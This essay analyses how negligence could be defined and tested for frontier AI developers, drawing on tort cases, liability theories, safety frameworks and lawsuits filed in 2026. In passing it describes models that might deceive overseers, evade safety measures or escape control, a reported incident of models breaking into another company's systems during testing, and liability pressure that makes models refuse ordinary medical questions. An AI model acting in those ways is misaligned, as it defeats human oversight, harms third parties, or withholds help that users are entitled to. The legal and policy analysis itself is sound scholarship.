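# Defining and Testing Negligence in Frontier AI Development

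## What negligence means and what a testable definition needs

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Courts have long applied the idea to drivers, doctors and landowners. Legal scholars and policy researchers now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. This is difficult in practice because two people can agree on every fact about a model's launch and still disagree about whether the launch was careless.

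Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 May. Its staff spend nine days testing whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, and they find nothing alarming. An outside tester asks for three more weeks because the model did noticeably better on the last day, once it had better software tools. The company refuses and releases the model on schedule, and no harm follows. One reader of this record thinks nine days was plenty for a model only slightly stronger than the previous one, while another thinks a careful company would have waited. More facts won't help them much, because they already share the facts but have no agreed standard for how much testing was enough.

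Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree partly about whether developers will fix the problems they find. An agreed test of negligence would help assign blame, and it would also give both sides a way to check their views, including the claim that ordinary incentives will make advanced AI safe without dedicated extra effort ("safety by default").

### The four elements, and why breach matters most

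In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person who sues for negligence must ordinarily prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care (duty), the defendant failed to meet it (breach), that failure caused the injury (causation), and the injury is of a kind that courts compensate (damage), usually bodily harm or damage to property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal collision. Motorists owe other road users reasonable care, looking at the phone is the breach, and the death would not have happened without it. According to the UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia reference site, courts have listed anywhere from two to five elements, and the five-element version splits causation into whether the breach led to the injury and whether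 the link was too remote to count.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that modern courts tend to define duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that defendants seldom contest it. Causation is harder to establish. A developer sued over a misused model could argue that nobody could have foreseen what a stranger would type into it. Choi replies that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, and he gives little weight to the argument that the model is itself an independent actor whose behaviour breaks the causal link between the developer and the injury.

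A legal claim for negligence requires harm as well as a lack of care. Choi writes that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but a court will not find that driver negligent, because nobody was hurt. That rule is sensible for deciding who owes compensation but poor for judging a company's conduct, since a developer that skipped an essential test was equally careless whether or not it got lucky. For judging conduct, a broader definition of negligence is more useful, namely a failure to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken in the same position, whether or not harm followed, which makes breach the main subject.

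An assessor judges breach by comparing a developer's conduct with a required level of precaution, which lawyers call the standard of care. Courts set this standard objectively. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, in which a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. His attempt to reduce the risk made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable. A developer whose staff sincerely believed that nine days of testing was enough is in the same position as the farmer. Their sincerity affects how harshly they should be judged, but it doesn't settle whether the developer breached the standard of care.

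The standard does vary with the role. Choi suggests that a court might expect someone who builds AI models to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but compare a data analyst who cleans training data only with a high school or college graduate. Nobody would have to use the latest research before it was well established in practice. A separate choice is how high to set the standard for a frontier developer, and whether to determine it by weighing the cost of precautions against expected harm or by looking at industry practice.

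### Accident, recklessness and strict liability

Harm alone does not prove negligence. If a company took every precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and its model still injured someone, the injury was an accident and the company was not at fault. Under strict liability, taking those precautions is no defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts a driver with someone who blasts rock with dynamite. The driver has a duty not to injure people by driving negligently, while the blaster has a duty not to injure people by blasting, however carefully it is done.

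An assessor applying strict liability to an AI company would therefore have to show that the company's model caused the injury, but could ignore how many days anyone spent on testing. This makes strict liability attractive when the company holds nearly all the information about its own precautions. Choi describes the usual argument for it: the party that knows best how to prevent the harm must either use that knowledge or pay. He adds that the argument depends on developers knowing how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Where they don't, strict liability works only as a deterrent penalty. It also leaves the public without a verdict on whether anyone was careless, which is the issue in disputes like the one over the invented launch.

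Recklessness differs from negligence in what the person knew. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes in the United States, a person who acts recklessly "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A person who acts negligently should have been aware of such a risk. In both cases, the risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state statute modelled on the code, reports the drafters' view that someone can knowingly create even a substantial risk without being reckless if the purpose is proper. The drafters give the example of a surgeon. A developer that knowingly released a risky model could offer a similar defence, and its critics would then have to argue about whether the purpose justified the risk.

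According to a criminal-law text on Open Casebook, a site for legal teaching materials, the code and many jurisdictions set a higher bar for criminal negligence than for a civil claim, so the code's wording needs some care when applied to civil fault. The distinction between a risk someone knew about and one they should have known about still applies. A company that never checked whether its model could help someone make a weapon, when any reasonable developer would have checked, was negligent. If its managers read a test result showing that the model could help and released the model anyway to beat a competitor, they look reckless.

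Outsiders can rarely tell these two companies apart, because they differ only in what their managers had read and understood. Often outsiders don't need to, since conduct bad enough to count as reckless also falls below reasonable care. An assessor who cannot see the internal messages can still find negligence based on the visible conduct and leave open what the managers knew.

### One careless decision, or a careless company

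The Congressional Research Service explains that under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer may have to pay when an employee carelessly crashes the company car on company business. This can happen even if the employer trained its drivers well and checked their records every year. A judgment on this basis shows that an employee was careless once, but it shows very little about how the company is run.

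Negligence can also lie in an organisation's habits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on research by Juraku and Sugawara into how Japan governed its nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Juraku and Sugawara found a system that encouraged the "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", in which serious safety problems persisted beneath formal compliance procedures. This could happen without anyone making a spectacularly bad decision, because people learned which questions not to ask.

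Judging a single decision takes different evidence from judging a habit. For a single decision, an assessor needs a record of what the staff knew at the time, who approved the release, which precautions were available and how long they would have taken. For a habit, the assessor needs a series of decisions, ideally including some that turned out well, and some knowledge of what happened to employees who raised problems. One bad launch is weak evidence of a habit. A bad habit is a good reason to look harder at a particular launch, but it doesn't prove that the people responsible for that launch were careless.

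### Where care can fail in a model's life

Kierans and colleagues argue that the risks emerge during AI development, since someone could steal a model, or a model could escape its developer's control, before any customer has used it. They therefore object to how public debate about AI companies tends to focus on the day of release.

A company first trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers until the network performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company can fail to take care at this stage by having poor security or by not checking what the model can do until training is over. Kierans and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model may pose risks during training itself, as it develops abilities that could let it deceive people or get around safety measures. The EU AI Act already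 attaches some duties at this stage. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), regardless of how anyone plans to use the model.

A developer can also be negligent in testing its models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking computer networks. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a stated threshold. Staff can omit an evaluation, run it so poorly that a dangerous model would pass, or fail to act on a worrying result. The test itself can be hazardous. A model that is good at breaking into networks needs containment, meaning measures that keep it from reaching systems outside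 the test, and a company can neglect these measures even if it is careful about everything else.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often comes before any public release. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, and that these systems may help build their successors under less and less human oversight. Outside regulators might see none of this. On this view, a company that postpones its main safety tests until just before release has already taken much of the risk the tests were meant to reduce.

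Release is the stage with the most public evidence. The developer usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which reports the model's tests and safeguards. The developer can fail to take care by releasing the model before staff have finished or understood the tests, or by publishing a card that omits a result users needed. Its obligations continue after release, because users and outside researchers find problems that the developer missed, and somebody has to act on their reports.

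These stages overlap. A company may test a partly trained model, or let its engineers use a model while evaluations are still running. An assessor therefore has to identify which decision they are judging, and what the people who made it knew at the time, before asking whether it was careless.

### Speeding and driving carelessly

A dispute similar to the one over the invented launch arose in Montana, which had no numerical daytime speed limit in the 1990s. State law required people to drive in a "careful and prudent manner", no faster than was reasonable given the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead. One morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and ticketed him.

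The facts were mostly undisputed in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), a Montana Supreme Court case. Stanko agreed that he had driven at 85 miles per hour, in daylight, on a dry road with almost no traffic, in a nearly new sports car with good tires. The road was also narrow, with no shoulders, some hills and curves, and an occasional frost bump. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable there. Stanko thought it was fine and said he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident, but two juries convicted him.

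The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction and struck down the speed provision. The officer had offered no opinion on what a reasonable speed would have been, and the state's Attorney General could not name one either. He told the judges that it would depend on the conditions and the officer's judgement. About 190 officers were on the road, with no guidelines on what speeds were unreasonable. The judges also complained that the statute listed factors but not how to weigh them against each other.

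Montana lacked an operational definition, meaning one under which stated observations settle whether the term applies. "Speeding" has one in a state with a posted limit. If the limit is 75 and the radar reads 85, the driver was speeding. Montana adopted a daytime limit of 75 in 1999, according to *Reasonable and Prudent*, an article from STLE, a society of lubrication engineers. The change also let drivers know in advance what counted as a violation. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards, as when a Montana jury in 1996 decided what "reasonable" meant for a driver who had already been charged.

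A testable definition of negligence should be both reliable and valid, and it is easy to improve one by weakening the other. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Ten officers shown a recording of Stanko's drive would all agree that 85 is more than 75, but they might split six to four on whether he drove carelessly (the split is invented). Validity is the degree to which a definition identifies what it is meant to identify. "Speeding" is a reliable definition of careless driving, but its validity is middling because it includes the attentive driver doing 80 on an empty road at noon and excludes the one doing 60 in fog while reading a text message.

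A workable compromise is to break carelessness down into indicators. An indicator is one observable practice or omission that counts towards a finding of negligence without settling it alone. For driving, holding a phone is one indicator, and following the car ahead by less than two seconds is another. The Montana judges came close to proposing a third when they observed that working out a reasonable speed would require calculating sight distances and stopping distances. An engineer can measure whether a driver is going too fast to stop within the stretch of road in view, and this has far more to do with danger than whether the driver is exceeding a round-number speed limit. The judges' complaint about weighting still applies. Someone has to decide in advance how much each indicator counts, or assessors will still be relying on their own judgement.

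The ruling still allows for judgement. The judges left Montana's offences of careless and reckless driving in place, and objected specifically to criminal punishment for speed when nobody had told drivers what speed was criminal. A researcher assessing a company's launch, or a court deciding who pays for an injury, can use a vaguer standard than criminal punishment requires. But different people must be able to apply it to the same record with broadly the same result.

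Existing standards for AI are closer to Montana's old statute than to a posted speed limit. Choi's example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists broad principles such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and states that experts have not agreed on how to measure these principles. An outsider can often check from a system card whether a developer reported any test of its model's hacking ability. But two honest assessors may disagree about whether nine days of such testing was adequate until somebody defines "adequate". Defining it only as a number of days would invite the failure that Juraku and Sugawara found in Japan, where safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in place.

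## Choosing the standard a developer is held to

An assessor needs a standard to judge whether nine days of testing was enough. The five candidates are the burden of more testing weighed against the harm it would have prevented, industry custom, the best practice any competitor has already shown, the company's own published commitments, and statute. The same launch can meet one of these standards and fail another. Each standard also leads to a predictable kind of mistake, either excusing a careless company or condemning a careful one.

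### Cost against expected harm

In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of some barges, and the barge *Anna C* broke loose. It drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the day before. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs could have pumped the barge out. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

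In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reduced the problem to algebra. Call the probability of the accident P, the size of the loss L and the burden of the precaution B. An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so it is more accurate to count only the part of the risk that the precaution removes:

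B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose a developer could postpone a launch by four weeks for more testing. The delay would cost $200 million, and the accident it might prevent would cause $50 billion in losses. The developer is required to delay only if doing so would cut the probability of the accident by more than 0.4 percentage points ($200 million divided by $50 billion). If the extra testing would lower the probability from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $500 million in expected losses, and launching on schedule would be negligent. A reduction from 2% to 1.9% would prevent only $50 million in expected losses, so launching on schedule would be reasonable.

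Nobody can measure whether the true reduction is 1 point or 0.1, even by counting accidents. Suppose a researcher accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of catching one that is. Telling a 2% accident rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 launches with the delay and as many without it, and telling 2% from 1.9% would take about 300,000 of each. The industry has nothing like that many launches, and every new model differs from the one before. Experts can still offer estimates, but the company's expert and its critic's expert could honestly differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

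The possible loss and the cost of the delay are also uncertain. If the possible loss is $5 billion, the developer has a duty to delay only if that reduces the risk by more than 4 points. If it is $500 billion, the threshold falls to 0.04 points. The cost of the delay is estimated from the company's own sales forecasts, which outsiders seldom see, and it should also include losses to everyone else. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that general-purpose models are especially likely to produce large benefits that their developers don't capture, such as better medical diagnosis. If waiting four weeks would cost users another $300 million in benefits, the threshold in the invented case rises from 0.4 points to 1 point.

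To apply the formula properly, an assessor needs estimates of all these quantities written down before the launch. Without them, an assessor using the formula tends to excuse a company that never investigated a risk and sincerely puts its probability near zero. But an assessor who includes human extinction in the possible loss will find almost any launch negligent, however much testing came first, because even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction would justify another month's delay.

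The formula works much better when the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents are far apart. A $100,000 test is worth running if it cuts the probability of a $50 billion loss by more than two in a million. No one needs precise measurements to conclude that a company should have run it.

### The custom of the industry

An assessor could avoid these estimates by asking what other developers normally do. Hand had dealt with that approach fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the bad weather, and a tug captain who heard them would have put into shelter. Neither tug had a working receiver, but the owners could fairly say that most tug companies didn't supply one.

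Hand held them responsible anyway. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable prudence, but said an entire trade can be slow to adopt an available, cheap device. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Choi applies the same principle to AI developers, arguing that complying with industry standards is not a full defence if the whole industry takes too little care.

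Evidence of industry custom is fairly easy to gather, since system cards and published safety frameworks describe much of what developers do. But an assessor who relies on custom will excuse every company in a careless industry. This is a particular worry at the frontier, where there are so few companies that two or three can change the custom by skipping the same precaution. Relying on custom can also lead an assessor to condemn a company that has replaced the usual test with a better one.

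Choi thinks custom may nevertheless suit AI. Courts already judge doctors and lawyers by custom because those professions disagree about best practice, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school is not negligent merely because most doctors would have acted differently. AI methods are changing quickly, and Choi sees value in leaving room for different approaches. He adds that this standard differs from industry self-regulation because experts would have to testify in court about what the custom is, and some practices are so obviously unacceptable that no expert is needed. He suggests compiling lists of the worst practices in AI development, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

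The list of worst practices seems the most useful part of this proposal, because assessors could use it without first agreeing on what good practice is. The comparison with medicine is weaker. Doctors have had time to learn, from treating millions of patients in thousands of hospitals, which customs kill patients. A custom among five AI companies may be only two years old and may have lasted only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

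### The best practice a competitor has shown

At least one tug company was already fitting radios in 1928, which made it hard to argue that they were impractical. Similarly, if one AI developer has taken a precaution and stayed in business, an assessor can expect a rival with a similar model to have a good reason for not taking it.

Ramakrishnan gives two possible examples. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model because of its hacking ability, and several developers now monitor conversations for signs that a user is in serious distress. He imagines a developer that doesn't use such monitoring, though it is readily available, and whose model then gives a suicidal user information that helps him kill himself. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might reasonably set a high bar for such claims but shouldn't rule them out.

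To apply this standard, the assessor needs to know what precaution the competitor took, when its rivals could have learned of it, roughly what it cost, and whether the two models posed similar risks. Groups that score developers' safety frameworks supply some of this information. The cost is usually the hardest to find out, because a company may announce a precaution without saying how many staff it took.

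The standard is unfair to a company that deals with the same danger in another way. A developer that never gave its model internet access doesn't need a rival's elaborate system for monitoring that access. The standard is also hard on a small company if the precaution takes a hundred engineers. And if nobody has yet tried an obvious precaution, no developer is faulted for omitting it. Choi's view that developers need not adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established suggests that rivals should also have some time to copy a new practice before an assessor counts its absence against them.

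A company that adopts an expensive precaution raises the standard for its competitors, and this may be one of its reasons for adopting it. Competitors may argue that the precaution was for show. An assessor should therefore look for evidence that the precaution reduced the risk, for example by catching a problem that other tests had missed.

### The developer's own commitments

Judging a company by its own promises is easier because the assessor needs only the published safety framework and a record of what the company did. The company would also find it hard to argue that it didn't know the rules or that they were impossible to follow.

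The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how specific such promises can be. A company that adopted it would promise to run short evaluations each time a model's effective compute (its training computation, adjusted for better methods) doubled, after each later phase of training, and before giving new teams access or giving the model new tools. If the company gave a model a web browser in March and had no evaluation on file from before that date, it would have broken its promise.

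If assessors judged developers only by whether they kept their promises, developers would promise less in their next frameworks. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Alder promises six dangerous-capability evaluations before each launch and completes five, while Birch promises two and completes both. An assessor who looks only at promises would fault Alder and clear Birch, although Alder did more than twice as much testing. A developer that promised only to "test as appropriate" could hardly fail such an assessment, and one that published no promises could not fail it at all.

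A company that expects to miss a commitment in its framework can rewrite the framework the week before launch and comply with the new version. An assessor can guard against this by using the version in force when training began and asking the company to justify any weakening since then. If the company promised little from the start, these steps don't help, and the assessor needs a standard the company didn't write.

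A developer's broken promise is still evidence of what its staff considered reasonable care. When they wrote that a test was necessary before launch, they made that judgment without a pressing deadline. If the company then skipped the test, the assessor should ask what changed. Sometimes the company has a good reason, such as discovering that the test didn't work.

### Statutes and codes of practice

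Legislators can require developers to make promises, so that developers can't simply stay silent. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ramakrishnan summarises both as requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. Developers must disclose their precautions against severe misuse, such as an attack on critical infrastructure that could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars in damage.

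These are mainly duties of disclosure. The passage of SB 53 that METR quotes requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. A company could satisfy that wording by accurately describing a feeble approach. The California statute also imposes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. That turns a published promise into a legal duty, but it also carries over the problem with Alder and Birch. A $1 million penalty would not by itself be enough to make a company accept a delay that costs $200 million.

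The European Union's requirements are more detailed about how a company should work. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Signing the accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies with the act. METR based its draft framework mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, so the draft gives a reasonable idea of what signing involves, though METR warns that the draft may not fully comply.

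Under METR's draft, a company assesses risks from the start of the first large training run until the model is no longer in use. It always covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. Before putting a model on the market, the company completes a full assessment and writes a report on the risks and safeguards. Independent evaluators get access to the most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. METR notes that the Code leaves each company to define its own risk tiers, the capability levels at which it must add safeguards.

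The Code also commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going "beyond best practice". Read literally, this standard is more demanding than any competitor's best practice. Compliance with it is also much harder to check than whether a report exists, since experts can disagree about where the forefront is.

To establish a breach of statute, an assessor needs filings, published documents and sometimes a regulator's findings. Choi explains that under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can by itself prove unreasonable conduct. Complying with official standards is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. This is sensible, because a company can file every report on time and still ignore what the reports describe. It can also breach a statute harmlessly by filing a thorough report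 one day late. And a small company may fall outside a duty written for large developers even though its model is just as dangerous.

An assessor can combine several standards. Competitors' demonstrated practice is the best candidate for the main test, because outsiders can check much of it and it improves as the industry learns. A broken promise or a breach of statute can serve as an indicator of negligence. Hand's formula is useful for identifying cheap precautions that nobody has taken, and for judging a developer's claim that copying a rival would have cost far more than it was worth.

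### Whether fault should matter at all

Many legal scholars would prefer to hold AI developers strictly liable, which would avoid the need to choose a standard of care. Ramakrishnan disagrees with this majority and defends negligence with some changes, partly because it covers more situations. Product liability law mostly applies to things that companies sell, but a model can also cause harm when its developer uses it internally or gives it away, or when a thief copies its weights. The general duty to take reasonable care applies in all these situations.

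His main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that developers don't capture. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer must pay for the theft merely because its model taught well, it has a reason to make the model teach worse. Similarly, a developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses will train its model to refuse ordinary questions about them. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if providing the information was unjustified.

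An English court gave the classic reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which was that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should stop using it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, answers that governments should directly subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by making its model refuse any request that might lead to a lawsuit. To correct this, officials would need to subsidise specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise.

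Weil and others also propose a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. The ability to design new pathogens might count, but the ability to send emails quickly would not. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues along these lines after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing in July 2026. He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains seriously dangerous even when everyone is careful. He says that under a negligence rule, judges and jurors might have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for risks of physical harm, while many AI incidents involve stolen data or money.

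Porcaro is right about the difficulty, as the four-week delay illustrates. Under strict liability, the developer rather than the court would have to estimate whether the delay cuts the risk by 1 point or by 0.1.

Ramakrishnan sees legal and practical obstacles to applying the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have usually applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. Under the *Third Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use can't qualify as abnormally dangerous, and dangerous capabilities may soon be common. It is also unclear which capabilities would qualify. A model might carry out a cyberattack alone, find flaws in sophisticated software, or find flaws only in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that a court could separate these capabilities only by asking how much risk each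 creates and whether there is a good reason to release it, which is much the same as the negligence inquiry.

His other argument concerns companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. He imagines a developer choosing between three safety programmes. Spending $10 million leaves a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, $50 million leaves 0.5%, and $200 million leaves 0.1%. Under Hand's formula, the developer must fund the $200 million programme, because the extra $150 million reduces expected losses by $800 million.

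Suppose the company is worth $35 billion (an invented figure) and can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the $50 million programme has an expected cost of $225 million, which is the price of the programme plus a 0.5% chance of losing $35 billion. The $200 million programme has an expected cost of $235 million, so the company saves money by choosing the weaker one. Under negligence, a company that chooses the $200 million programme has taken reasonable care and owes nothing after a catastrophe. Its expected cost is then $200 million rather than $225 million, so it chooses the safer programme.

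On these figures, though, a negligence rule gives better results only for companies worth between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. Under either rule, a poorer company would choose a weaker programme and a richer one would choose the best programme. The calculation also assumes that a court can tell which programme was reasonable. Insolvency is therefore an argument for a negligence rule, but its strength depends on the company's wealth and the cost of the precautions.

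Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" within negligence law for injured people who can't find out what a company did wrong. If a chatbot actively encourages a child to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone, without expert testimony or internal documents. In a more aggressive version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful. He suggests several ways to define a malfunction: conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

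Ramakrishnan reasons that a model seldom behaves very badly unless the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. This argument is more convincing for a failure that recurs than for one that happens once. A model that holds a billion conversations will probably produce a few terrible ones even if its developer was very careful. An assessor should therefore treat a malfunction as a good reason to investigate, and give it more weight if the same behaviour appears whenever anyone tests for it.

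Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage companies from looking for risks or disclosing what they find. If a company runs a test and gets an alarming result, it has created evidence that it knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. It may also be negligent if it never runs the test, but that would be harder to prove. This worries him because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. He concludes that lawsuits after the fact are not enough, and that government bodies or credible independent experts should check in advance that developers are investigating properly.

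### The lawsuits filed in 2026

Recent lawsuits by governments and nonprofits may not clarify how much care a developer owes, since they rely mainly on other areas of law. In November 2026, the nonprofits Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The claim rests on California's unfair competition law, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems, forcing the groups to divert resources from other work.

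The complaint also alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the plaintiffs proved that the companies knew they had no such method, that would suggest recklessness more than negligence. The order the plaintiffs seek would stop all five companies alike, so a judge could grant it without deciding which had been more careful.

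Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges that they put speed to market ahead of safety, disregarded warnings from inside and outside the company, and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These claims amount to allegations of carelessness, though the state presents the case mainly as one of deceptive practices.

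On 28 September, Florida asked the judge for a pretrial order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. The request was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times report.

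Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. The suits make claims under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. No court has found these allegations to be true. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

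The states' demands include a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are "aligned with human values". An order in those words would have the same defect as Montana's old speed law, because it would not specify what OpenAI has to show or who would judge it.

*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts accept the second argument, injured people will have to rely more on ordinary negligence, and the choice of standard will matter more.

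### Six fields for any definition

Whichever standard an assessor chooses, "the company tested too little" is too vague to check. A usable definition of negligence must specify six things: who has the duty, what triggers it, what it requires, the deadline, which exceptions are allowed, and what evidence shows whether the duty was met. One clause in METR's draft, on repeating the full risk assessment after release, specifies all six.

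| Field | What it must settle | METR's clause on repeat assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The company responsible and the models covered | The developer, for its most capable models on the market |
| Trigger | The event that starts the duty | The model is on the market |
| Required act | What the company must do | A full assessment of large-scale risks, with safeguards to match |
| Deadline | The latest acceptable time | At least every six months |
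| Permitted exceptions | When the company may skip the act | The model and its uses haven't changed since the last report to the EU AI Office; a more capable model will replace it at the top within a month; or it counts as similarly safe or safer on every risk |
| Evidence | What an assessor can inspect | The updated risk report and the company's records |

The trigger for a duty needs care because of Ramakrishnan's warning. If a duty begins only when staff discover a danger, a company can avoid the duty by not looking for dangers. A release date or a doubling of training computation is a better trigger because it occurs whether or not anyone has looked.

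Exceptions can also undermine an otherwise clear definition. Under METR's clause, a company can skip the repeat assessment if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. That is reasonable if the stronger model arrives on time. But if the launch keeps slipping by three weeks, the older model could stay in use for most of a year without another full assessment, even though no one decided to skip it. A definition can prevent this by ending the exception on the originally planned launch date.

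## Defining a skipped or inadequate evaluation

Outsiders often can't tell whether a frontier developer skipped an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Skipping one should still be the easiest kind of carelessness to define, because most developers say they run these tests.

### Four failures that look alike

If the company in the hypothetical 1 May launch had published no system card that day, outsiders could not have told why from the launch alone. Its staff might never have tested the model's hacking ability, or might have tested it badly, for instance by giving the model no tools to hack with. They might also have tested it well and kept the results private, or written a report that the company would publish on 29 May.

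These failures should be judged differently. A company that ran no test didn't know what it was releasing, but one that ran a bad test may be in a worse position, because its staff now believe they have checked. If the staff tested the model properly and published nothing, they took care over the release, but nobody outside the company can check their conclusion. If they published four weeks late, outsiders couldn't check it during those four weeks.

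A late report can also conceal a late test. If the report of 29 May describes a test that staff ran on 12 May, the company released the model before testing it. An assessor can spot this only if the report gives the date of each test.

Dated test logs, which a company can easily produce, would usually show whether it skipped an evaluation or ran an inadequate one. If the company refuses to provide them, the assessor should count that as an indicator of negligence and record "no evidence of testing" rather than "not tested", because the company may have run tests it didn't disclose.

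### Which version to test

Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Requiring every test to use the final version would force a company to leave a finished model idle for weeks, but if any checkpoint were allowed, the company could test an early one that was much weaker than the model it sold.

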